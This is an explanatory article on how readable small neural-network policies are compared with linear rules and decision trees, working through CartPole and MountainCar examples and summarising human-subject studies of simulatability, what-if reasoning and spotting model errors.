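# How interpretable small neural network policies are compared with linear and rule-based models

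## Three ways to write a policy

A policy is a function from an observed state to an action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, but an engineer can also write a policy by hand. Some policies are weighted sums, some are sets of if-then rules, and many of those that reinforcement learning produces are neural networks. A small network has up to several thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), compared with billions in a language model. Even so, someone who reads through a small network's parameters will find no obvious reason for anything the policy does.

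An engineer whose robot keeps falling over needs such reasons to find the fault. Someone certifying a controller must know how it will act in untested situations. A patient may want to contest a dose that a policy chose, and a pilot taking back the controls needs to know roughly what the machine was about to do. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite medicine as a field that needs readable policies.

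### The task

CartPole is a standard practice problem in the field, and it is small enough to work through on paper. Gymnasium is a widely used library of such problems, and its documentation page *Cart Pole* defines this one as follows. A pole stands on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At each step the agent observes the state, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity ẋ, the pole's angle from the vertical θ (in radians) and the pole's angular velocity θ̇. The agent then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, and receives a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a perfect policy earns 500.

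All the calculations below use the state x = 0.10, ẋ = 0.20, θ = 0.05, θ̇ = −0.30. The cart is slightly right of centre and moving further right. The pole leans about three degrees to the right but is swinging back to the left.

### The same decision in three forms

A linear policy scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the action with the higher score:

score = w₁x + w₂ẋ + w₃θ + w₄θ̇ + b

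Each action has its own four weights and its own constant b, so two actions need 10 parameters and 8 multiplications. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so we can subtract one formula from the other and keep five numbers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gives a rule of this kind that kept the pole up for all 500 steps in each of 100 test episodes. The rule pushes right if 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇ is above zero, and left otherwise. For the example state, the sum is 0.10 + 0.34 + 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.34, so the rule pushes right.

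The first term nudges the cart further right when it is already too far right, which tips the pole to the left. The pushes that later catch the pole then bring the cart back. A shorter rule, which leaves out the cart, is to push right if 3θ + θ̇ is above zero. *CDT* (2020), a paper on tree-shaped policies, cites this rule as a heuristic solution. In the example state, the sum is 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, so the rule pushes left.

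A rule-based policy replaces the arithmetic with if-then tests. In an ordinary decision tree each test compares one input with a threshold, and the result determines which test comes next, until a leaf gives the action. A small tree for CartPole can have this shape:

- if θ̇ ≤ t₁: push left when θ ≤ t₂, otherwise right
- if θ̇ > t₁: push left when θ ≤ t₃, otherwise right

This tree has three tests and four leaves, and each decision uses two of the tests. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts two parameters per test, the choice of input and the threshold. By that count, this tree has six parameters, in addition to the four actions at its leaves.

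Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees directly on the task and got near-optimal returns with just four leaves. They also described a tree in words. When the pole leans and turns to the same side, the rule is to push towards that side. When it leans one way and turns the other, the push goes towards the side it leans to, which is right in the example state. Taken literally, this description reduces to "push towards the lean", which needs only one test. But the two halves of the tree are not quite equal, presumably because their thresholds differ slightly, and the description omits the thresholds.

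Rules can also form a list or a short program, and programs often mix the forms. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes controllers that an evolutionary search found with help from a language model. Its best pole-balancing program computes a weighted sum much like Kundu's, multiplies one of the weights by 1.8 when the pole is falling outwards, and has separate overrides for when the pole is close to toppling.

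A tree that tests one input at a time has trouble representing a rule that compares two inputs. *EVOTER* (2022), a paper on evolved rule sets, gives an example from CartPole in which a rule compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. On a chart of velocity against angle, the border between "left" and "right" is a sloping line. A tree of single-input tests can cut only parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the line with steps, and a tree four levels deep still did this poorly. An oblique tree can cut along the slope because its tests compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) defines its interpretable policies this way. When there are only two actions, a linear policy is an oblique tree with one test.

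A neural network chains many weighted sums together. The CartPole network in Kundu's experiments has two hidden layers of 64 units each between the four inputs and the two action scores, and the networks that Vos and Verwer trained for comparison have hidden layers of the same size. In formulas:

h₁ = f(W₁s + b₁)

h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂)

scores = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here s is the four inputs, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and the policy again takes the action with the higher score. The activation function f acts on each hidden unit separately. Without f, the three lines would be equivalent to one linear policy. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Kundu's networks and those of Vos and Verwer instead use tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

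Suppose a hidden unit has invented weights of 0.5, −0.4, 2.0 and 1.0 and an invented constant of 0.1. In the example state, its sum is 0.05 − 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.13. With ReLU the unit outputs 0, so it has no influence on this decision. If the pole were swinging back more slowly, at −0.10, the sum would be 0.07, and the unit would pass 0.07 to all 64 units in the next layer. With tanh the unit outputs −0.129 in the first case, so it still has some influence. There are 127 more hidden units to work through, and the 64 in the second layer have 64 inputs each.

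The first layer has 4 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 320 parameters. The second has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 and the output layer has 64 × 2 + 2 = 130, for a total of 4,610. Each decision uses every weight once, so it takes 256 + 4,096 + 128 = 4,480 multiplications.

| Form of the CartPole policy | What it stores | Work for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | 10 parameters | 8 multiplications |
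| Decision tree with four leaves | 3 tests, 4 actions | 2 comparisons |
| Network with two hidden layers of 64 | 4,610 parameters | 4,480 multiplications |

At ten seconds per multiplication, a person with a pencil would need about a minute and a half to work out one decision with the linear policy and more than twelve hours with the network. One step of CartPole lasts a fiftieth of a second. The two columns don't always rise together. A very large tree may take only a dozen comparisons per decision, so Kohler and colleagues measure a policy's size and running time separately.

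On CartPole, the extra parameters don't improve the return. Vos and Verwer report an average return of 492.6 for their networks and 493.8 for trees with at most 16 leaves, a difference well within the spread between training runs. CartPole is easy, though, and in a harder version, where the pole starts out hanging down, they needed trees with 64 leaves or more.

Even a network with thousands of parameters can behave simply. Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write the CartPole network's weights with no training and no test runs. The model put the weighted sum quoted above into the network using six non-zero numbers and left the other 4,604 at zero. Four weights form the sum in one hidden unit, and two more carry it through the second layer to an output. Since tanh preserves the sign of a number, the network chooses the same action as the weighted sum. This network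 is easy to read, but training does not normally leave thousands of zeros, so a trained network with equally simple behaviour can look like 4,610 unrelated numbers.

### Readable as built, or explained afterwards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In the first, the policy is readable as built, because the rules or equation are the policy itself. The second, post-hoc explanation, is produced after training for a policy that is not readable. It may score how much each input contributed to a decision, or it may be a simpler model trained to copy the network's outputs (distillation).

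The same tree can play either part. If the tree pushes the cart, then the tree is the policy, and an accurate reading of it is an accurate account of the machine. If a network pushes the cart and the tree only describes the network, the tree may be wrong, and nothing on its face will show it. (Whether people can in fact follow a given tree or formula is a separate matter, which takes experiments with people to settle.)

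Fidelity is how closely an explanation or copy matches the network it describes. It is usually measured as the share of states on which both choose the same action. Fidelity is the first thing to check about a copy, but it doesn't apply to a policy that is readable as built, because there is no second model to compare it with.

### Matching actions and matching returns

A copy of a policy can have high fidelity without earning the same return as the original, or the reverse. The two linear rules above push in opposite directions in the example state, although both are meant to keep the pole up.

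Kundu measured the gap on two other Gymnasium tasks. The reference policies there are hand-written controllers, so these are not cases of distillation, but the comparison works the same way. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses one point per step. A simple rule that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving averages −119.5. One of the networks that Claude wrote agreed with this rule on 95% of the states it visited and averaged −103.7, about sixteen steps faster. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags, a well-known hand-written controller scores 256.6. Two networks that Claude revised after test flights scored 266.9 and 277.4, so they land the craft at least as well, but they agreed with the controller on only 49% and 67% of visited states and would be poor descriptions of it.

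The opposite case, in which a tiny mismatch does a lot of harm, is more worrying for anyone who relies on a copy. It arises because a policy's action helps to produce the next state, so a single different choice can lead the copy into situations that the original would never have met. A classifier that sorts loan applications, by contrast, can get one wrong without changing who applies next.

For example, Kundu also had Claude repair a MountainCar network that never reached the flag, and all five repairs installed the rule of pushing in the direction the car is moving. That rule doesn't specify what to do when the car is at rest, as it is at the start of every episode. One repaired network pushes right from rest and the other four push left. Pushing left first adds about 11 steps on average, and in one of 1,024 test episodes it sent the car into the left-hand wall, after which the car ran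 out of time.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) quotes a worst-case formula from earlier work. If a copy picks the wrong action with probability ε in each state, and an episode lasts H steps, the loss of return can grow in proportion to εH², up to a ceiling of H. H is squared because the formula assumes the learner cannot recover from a mistake. With H = 500 and one wrong action in 2,500 states (99.96% fidelity), εH² is 100 points out of 500, ignoring constant factors. If each mistake lost one point and had no further consequences, the expected loss would be 0.2 points. The loss in CartPole is usually smaller than the formula gives, since the next push can undo a bad one. But the paper proves that no imitation method can avoid the H² growth without further assumptions about the task.

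A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which states it was measured on. A copy may match the network almost perfectly on the states the network visits, yet choose wrong actions in the states it reaches through its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a well-known remedy, a training method called DAgger. It collects the states the copy reaches and looks up what the original network would have done there.

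The same drift limits explanations of single decisions. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, argue that an interpretation of one state is less informative for a policy than for a classifier, because replacing the policy with a simpler model changes which states come up. An explanation of why the cart went right at step 40 may be correct for that step, but a simplified policy built on it may never reach the state that the original policy reached at step 41.

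## What people can do with each kind of model

Researchers test whether people can follow a decision tree, a weighted sum or a neural network by giving them a task to do with the model and counting their correct answers. The results depend on both the task and how the model is laid out on the page.

### The tests

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input without a computer running the model. The experiments draw heavily on computer scientist Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and use the idea in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a person follows a single decision from the inputs to the output. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this. In the wide sense, a person takes in the whole model at once. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*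 (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this wide sense.

A deep tree can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. A patient person can follow any single decision in a tree with twelve levels of tests, but such a tree can have 4,096 leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton argues, and Slack and colleagues repeat, that a small network may be easier to interpret than a very large tree. The CartPole network that Claude wrote for Kundu is an extreme example, with only six nonzero numbers.

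A what-if question is about how the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the CartPole example, the pole was swinging back at −0.30, and we might want to know what the policy would do at −0.40. For the linear rule, we multiply the change by its weight to get 3.5 × −0.10 = −0.35. This lowers the sum from 0.34 to −0.01, so the rule now pushes left. For a tree, we only check whether the new value crosses a threshold on the path. For a network with hidden layers, the change spreads through every unit.

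Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer needs simulation to check that the score is correct, and what-if reasoning to argue how much it would change if some fact about the client were slightly different. Slack and colleagues treat a model as interpretable only if people can do both tasks, but a person may do all the arithmetic and still have no idea why the policy works.

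People also need to notice when a model is wrong. This is a separate skill from using the model, because someone can apply a rule perfectly and still fail to see that the answer is absurd.

### Trees, weighted sums and tiny networks

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and showed each person three models in random order: a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. The models gave yes-or-no outputs for made-up data with two, three or five inputs. The data had no real-world meaning, so participants could not use prior knowledge.

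Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the logistic regression as a form with a blank for each product and sum. The network used the same kind of form for every unit, with one page per layer. Participants first worked out the answer for one input, then gave the new answer after one of the numbers changed a little. For the regression and the network, they could still see their earlier calculations on the screen but had no blanks for new ones. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on either task. They analysed answers from the 930 people who passed an addition check and confirmed they had really tried.

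| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 465 |
| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 465 |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | about 233 |

Trees did best on every measure. The raw percentages overstate how many people could do the tasks with each of the three models, because half of all guesses are right. If everyone who couldn't do a task guessed, only about 54% of participants worked out the tree's answer, 27% the regression's and 20% the network's. On the what-if question, the network's figure falls to 7%.

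For simulation, the gap between the regression and the network is not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues suggest that this is because the two forms looked so similar. The form presented the network as a list of multiplications and additions, which someone who can use a calculator can complete. On the what-if question, people did clearly worse with the network than with the regression, and their 499 correct answers with the network were not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.78). That p-value includes a strict correction for the 28 tests the researchers considered. Without it, p would be about 0.03, so a few people may have been doing more than guessing.

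Slack and colleagues describe the networks as having one hidden layer of three units, which would mean 13 to 22 parameters. But the form they reproduce has two hidden layers of three units each, which makes 25 to 34. The larger figure is probably right, because the form is what people filled in. Either way, networks with fewer than 40 parameters were too hard for most people.

The same form also helps explain why the what-if question was so hard. The inputs are a = −85 and b = −17, and the question is what happens if a drops to −89. With the original inputs, the first hidden layer outputs 206.54, 16.42 and 0. The three sums in the second layer are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, so ReLU sets them all to zero. Only the final constant, −4.78, is left, and the answer is no. When a drops to −89, the first two units in the first layer rise to 216.22 and 17.26. Their weights into the second layer are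 all negative or zero, so none of those sums can rise, and the answer is still no.

Someone who understands ReLU can see without any new arithmetic that the second layer is switched off, but a person who has just filled in a page of blanks has no particular reason to notice this or to realize that it matters.

### Counting the steps

Slack and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict how hard a model of any type is for people. They chose the operation count, the number of elementary steps a computer takes to run the model on one input. If it predicted difficulty, researchers could estimate how hard a model is without recruiting participants.

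In a tree, each test takes three operations: fetching the input, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and comparing the input with the threshold. Reaching the leaf adds two more, so an answer five levels down takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32. The four-leaf CartPole tree needs 8.

The operation count predicted time well. People took longer when a model needed more operations, and some spent more than half an hour simulating a network. The researchers had planned to include data with ten inputs but dropped it after the pilot studies because people took too long. The count predicted accuracy less well. Accuracy fell as trees got deeper but showed no clear trend for the regressions and networks, perhaps because the study covered only a narrow range of sizes for each.

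People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may begin above about 100 operations. This figure is tentative. No tree or regression in the study needed as many operations as those networks, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something specific to networks. The exact limit hardly matters for the CartPole network, which has 4,480 multiplications, but it matters more for linear policies with dozens of inputs, which could exceed 100 operations even though they have no hidden units.

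### Tracing a CartPole policy

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) ran a small study with CartPole policies. They gave 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a network. For each model, participants traced the policy on five states and predicted its actions, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow". They rated the tree and the list much better than the network, and finished faster with them. The researchers don't report how many predictions were correct.

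The network in this study was unusual. To make the task less frustrating, Silva and colleagues binarised the weights, limiting each to one of two values. The network also had no activation functions, so it was in effect a linear policy. The network they originally meant to use was also linear, with about ten parameters, because they had found that CartPole networks did best with no hidden layer.

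The study compares rules with a simplified weighted sum. After the questionnaire, the researchers showed participants the unsimplified version, and participants consistently said they would have given up on it. Researchers usually consider a ten-parameter linear policy readable. The study is reasonable evidence, from a small group, that people prefer tracing a few tests to adding up a few products. The evidence is only indirect for networks with hidden layers, though hidden layers seem unlikely to make the task more pleasant.

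Layout may be part of the reason. Silva and colleagues found their own drawing of the linear policy exceptionally complicated, whereas nearly two thirds of Slack and colleagues' participants got the right answer from a logistic regression when they worked through it line by line on a form.

The rule lists were easy to use but performed worse than the other models. In the researchers' own tests, they averaged 414.4 points out of 500, compared with 499.5 for the trees and 500 for the network.

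Ratings are a doubtful guide to what people can do with a model. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested 231 people on a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car along a highway. Some participants saw the policy as a tree diagram, some as one of two text descriptions, and some as a program of if-else statements. All of these described the same policy correctly. Participants predicted the car's next few actions before and after seeing the explanation. The earlier predictions matter because most people already have some idea of how a car should drive.

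People rated the text as significantly more usable than the tree, but they predicted the car's behavior better with the tree. Ratings alone would have led the researchers to recommend the wrong format. Silva and colleagues' results are less likely to have this problem because their timings agree with their ratings, but we can't rule it out without accuracy figures.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also found that computer science experience affected how people perceived the explanations and how useful the explanations were to them. The introductory video, which showed some people the car driving safely and others the car crashing, affected both too. The policy's logic was no harder to read after a crash, so a test of an explanation may partly measure what people already think of the machine.

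### Which rules slow people down

Rule-based models vary a good deal. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants again could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367. They dropped most of the others for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task fairly well.

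Longer rule sets slowed people down slightly. Each extra rule added about one second to an answer, and each newly defined concept (a combination of conditions that the rules reuse) added about six. Over the whole range of the experiments, extra concepts added around 20 seconds and extra length around 10. Repeating the same input in several rules changed answer times by a few seconds at most, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

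People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out the conditions in full each time. Lage and colleagues think that separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan. If this carries over to policies written as programs, a program that defines "falling outwards" at the top and uses the term further down may take longer to read than one that repeats the conditions, even if its author finds it tidier.

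None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so Lage and colleagues suspect that the extra difficulty made people slower rather than less accurate. This may also be why their study found no drop in accuracy, while Slack and colleagues, who didn't exclude people for failing practice questions, found one for deeper trees.

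What-if questions were harder than simulation here too. People got fewer of them right and usually took about 10 to 20 seconds longer. In Slack and colleagues' study, people answered the what-if question faster, but they had just worked through the same model. Lage and colleagues' participants got a new alien with each question and had to work out both the original case and the changed one.

There is little evidence about how well people can use oblique trees, whose tests use weighted sums of inputs. Lage and colleagues mention a 2004 study in which people preferred trees with single-input tests, but a preference does not show that people can use those trees better.

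### Learning a whole model

Keller and colleagues come closest to testing whether people can take in a whole model. Their 186 participants played soldiers at a checkpoint and watched video clips of approaching vehicles. They had between 17 and 28 seconds before each vehicle arrived to apply a model that classified it as civilian or hostile. The model used three yes-or-no facts, which give eight possible cases: whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. The model is in effect a small policy, although the decision on one vehicle does not affect the next.

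Each participant learned one of three versions of the same model. A short tree checked one fact at a time and could stop after any of them. A complete tree always checked all three facts and had eight leaves. A table listed the eight cases with a risk figure for each. All three gave the same answer in every case, so any difference in participants' performance came from the model's format.

| | Short tree | Complete tree | Table |
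|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to master the model (median, minimum 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| People who later reproduced it perfectly from memory | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The differences in learning and errors are modest. Most of the effects that Keller and colleagues report are small or medium by their own statistics, although they describe all of them as large. The short tree and the table differed much more clearly in a surprise memory test 12 to 15 minutes later. People with lower numeracy scores also remembered the complete tree and the table less well, whereas the short tree was about equally easy for everyone.

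Decision tables sometimes come last, but in an earlier experiment on credit scoring, which Lage and colleagues cite, people were more accurate with them than with other formats. Tables suit someone who needs to look up one case but are less suitable for someone who has to remember the whole rule, such as a soldier at a checkpoint or a pilot taking back the controls.

Some participants simplified the model themselves. All three models reduce to one rule: treat the vehicle as hostile if it has a single occupant and at least one other warning sign. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table said afterwards that they had used this rule, compared with one user of the short tree. People given a long version of a model will sometimes look for a shorter one. They can find it when there are eight cases and three facts, but a network with continuous inputs has no such list of cases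 to simplify.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to be better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either could or couldn't see its weights. The researchers set up the models so that, for almost every apartment, all participants saw the same predicted price.

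People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what price it would give. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even the two groups that saw no weights. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, on apartments that cost $1.2 million on average. Everyone had seen ten example predictions beforehand, and these were apparently more useful than a list of eight weights.

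To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate of $1.5 million was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model barely corrected it, giving an average estimate of $1.48 million. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

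The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model and so had already looked properly at each apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that visible weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment by adding a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but when warned they did as well as those who saw no weights.

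The harm therefore seems to come from overloaded attention and is fairly easy to prevent. Someone reviewing a policy could do the same by deciding on the right action before looking at the policy's weights, and by having software flag unusual states. This extrapolates from results on apartment prices, but it takes little effort to try.

Seeing the model's weights also did not make people rely on it more when it was right. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to accept the model's price unchanged, but those who saw two weights adjusted it about as much as those who saw none.

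### Networks with thousands of parameters

None of these researchers tested people on a full policy network. The CartPole network, with 4,610 parameters, is well over a hundred times the size of the largest network in Slack and colleagues' study. It is too large to work through by hand, but people might learn to predict its actions in other ways, for example by watching it act. The apartment buyers who saw no weights learned something from ten examples, though they were predicting a linear model.

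The participants were also mostly members of the public who had a few minutes for each question. None of these studies included an engineer with a week, a plotting tool and permission to run the network on any state, who would be in a very different position. No participant had to predict a whole episode either. Tambwekar and Gombolay came closest by asking for the car's next few actions, but a person who can predict three steps of a CartPole policy may still not know whether the pole will be upright at step 500.

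## Reading linear and rule-based policies, and where it stops working

People find small trees and weighted sums much easier to read than small networks, so researchers often assume these forms are readable without arguing for it. But even a linear policy with nine numbers takes some care to read, and a large one can be as hard to understand as a network.

### A linear policy for MountainCar

Kohler and colleagues print a complete linear policy for MountainCar, the task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They show it in two versions. In one, the program loads the policy from a file and calls it in a single line, which would look the same for a network of any size. The other spells out the arithmetic:

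left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Here p is the car's position and v its velocity, which is positive when the car moves right. The policy takes the action with the highest score. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocities from −0.07 to 0.07, and the flag is at position 0.5. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the bottom of the valley.

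| State | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = −0.5, v = 0.01 | −0.218 | −0.302 | 0.518 | right |
| p = −0.5, v = −0.01 | 0.399 | −0.753 | 0.353 | left |

From these two states, the policy looks like the simple rule "push the way the car is moving". That is nearly right. To see where it goes wrong, we subtract the left score from the right score:

right − left = −1.732p + 39.067v − 0.521

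The policy prefers right to left when this difference is above zero, which happens when

v > (1.732p + 0.521) / 39.067

At p = −0.5 the right-hand side is −0.345 / 39.067, or about −0.0088. If the car is drifting left more slowly than that, the policy pushes it right, against its motion. The simple rule doesn't specify what to do when the car is at rest, but the formula does: the policy pushes right from anywhere in the starting range.

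The velocity at which the policy switches direction depends on the car's position. It is zero only when p is about −0.30, and it rises to 0.027 at p = 0.3, high on the right-hand slope. If the car is climbing there at 0.02, the policy pushes it left. This is a mistake, because under Gymnasium's equations of motion, steady pushes to the right would bring the car to the flag in 11 steps, whereas under this policy it turns back at about p = 0.375. We would have to run the simulation to find out how often the car reaches p = 0.3 at such a low speed.

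The third action needs one more subtraction:

no push − right = 0.558p + 14.355v − 0.684

At p = −0.5 this is above zero when v exceeds 0.963 / 14.355, or about 0.067, which is almost top speed. At p = 0.3 the policy already stops pushing at v = 0.036. The task subtracts one point per step whether or not the car pushes, so coasting does not reduce the penalty.

Dividing the right-minus-left formula by 1.732 doesn't change any decisions and gives a rule that someone could remember: prefer right to left when 22.6v is greater than p + 0.30. Because the policy has only two inputs, it also fits on one chart, with straight borders between the three actions. Akrour and colleagues mention a linear policy for medical treatment that was easy to understand for the same reason.

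### How coefficients mislead

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) repeats the usual reading of a linear model, that the size and sign of a weight directly show what the input contributes. This doesn't work for the MountainCar scores taken one at a time. Adding 100 times the velocity to all three scores would change their velocity weights but no decisions, so only the differences between scores can be interpreted. The constants matter too. Velocity has a weight of 22.592 in the "no push" score and only 8.237 in the "right" score, but at the bottom of the valley a car moving right coasts only near top speed, because the "no push" score has a much lower constant.

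Even in the differences, the size of a weight depends on the units of its input, so it can be a misleading guide to how much that input matters. In the right-minus-left formula, the weight on velocity is about 23 times the weight on position. But velocity's full range is only 0.14, which changes the difference by 5.5, while position's is 1.8, which changes it by 3.1. By this measure, velocity's effect is less than twice as large as position's.

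One remedy is to rescale every input by its typical spread before weighting it. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) did this to help training in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They give the example of one input that ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, where a small change to the first input's weight affects the action much more than the same change to the second's. Rescaling also makes the weights easier to compare, but a reader then needs each input's average and spread, as well as the weights, to work out an action.

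Correlated inputs make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose the CartPole robot has two sensors that both measure the pole's angle. The linear rule from earlier gives the angle a weight of 19. Training could put 19 on one sensor and 0 on the other, or 100 on one and −81 on the other, and the policy would act identically as long as the sensors agreed. The second version looks as if it responds to the two sensors in opposite ways. Its output would also change much more if one of them drifted.

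Weights also depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, vaccination may have a positive or negative association with flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

An input can have a large weight even when, on its own, it carries no information about the right action. Suppose one sensor measures the pole's lean plus the tilt of the floor, and another measures only the tilt. If the pole leans by 0.05 and the floor tilts by 0.20, the sensors read 0.25 and 0.20. A good policy would compute 19 × 0.25 − 19 × 0.20 = 0.95, which is what the linear rule gets from the lean itself. The two weights are equally large, although the second reading is useful only for cancelling the tilt in the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

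Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a brain surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights might cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, a classifier uses two measurements to distinguish two conditions. The first measurement averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. When noise raises the first by 1, the second falls by about 0.29 on average. The best linear classifier gives the first measurement a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, because 2 × 0.29 cancels more than half of the noise in the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone and 0.04 for the second.

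Part of that double weight again comes from units, since the second measurement varies much less than the first. If we rescale both to the same spread, the weight on the second is a little under half the weight on the first, which is still a lot for a measurement with no information of its own.

Haufe and colleagues address this by measuring how each input covaries with the model's output. In their example, the covariance is 2.67 for the first measurement and exactly 0 for the second, which shows that the second is the suppressor. Applying this check to a policy requires a record of the states it visits, and the result may change if a new policy visits different ones.

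Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that no model, however simple, can be interpreted unambiguously unless we know how its data arose. They imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may still need age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A patient who saw the weight on age could easily think that the model treats age itself as a risk.

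The argument applies to questions about why an input matters, not to simulation or what-if questions, which need only the weights. For example, if the floor sensor got stuck at zero, an engineer could work out the effect from its weight of −19.

### Thousands of weights

Humanoid is a simulated robot with two arms and two legs that has to learn to walk. Older versions of Gymnasium's *Humanoid* have 376 inputs and 17 outputs, one for the torque at each joint. Mania and colleagues trained linear policies that made this robot walk. Such a policy is a table of 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights, more than the CartPole network's 4,610 parameters. Working out one decision by hand would take almost 18 hours at ten seconds per multiplication.

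The linear policy still has one advantage over a network. If a single input changes, we can find the effect on all 17 torques with 17 multiplications. But inputs rarely change one at a time. Of the 348 inputs in Gymnasium's current version, 22 are positions and 23 are velocities. Most of the other 303 describe masses, motion and forces that depend on what the body is doing. If the knee bends a little faster, many of these inputs change too, and the weight on the knee's velocity gives only part of the effect.

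Gymnasium dropped the other 28 inputs because they were always zero. In the older version, 476 of the 6,392 weights therefore had no effect. Mania and colleagues' method changes all the weights at random and keeps the directions that raise the return, so it could make these weights large too. A reader who looked only at the table could not tell them from weights that have an effect.

A linear policy would be easier to read if it had fewer non-zero weights. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes lasso, which shrinks many of a linear model's weights to zero during training. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends such sparse models because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. A Humanoid policy with seven weights per joint would still have 119 weights, but an engineer could study one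 joint at a time. Some of the remaining weights could still belong to suppressors.

### Inputs that are formulas themselves

A linear policy with few weights can still be unreadable if nobody knows what its inputs mean. Akrour and colleagues distinguish policies that are linear in the state from policies that are linear in features, which are quantities computed from the state. The second kind may perform better but is harder to read.

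Suppose we add a third input to the MountainCar policy, the product of position and velocity, with a weight of 5 in the right score. The effect of velocity on that score is then 8.237 + 5p, where p is the position. This effect ranges from 2.2 at the left-hand wall to 10.7 at the flag, so no single weight describes it. With dozens of products and powers, a reader would have to recalculate the effect of each original input in every state.

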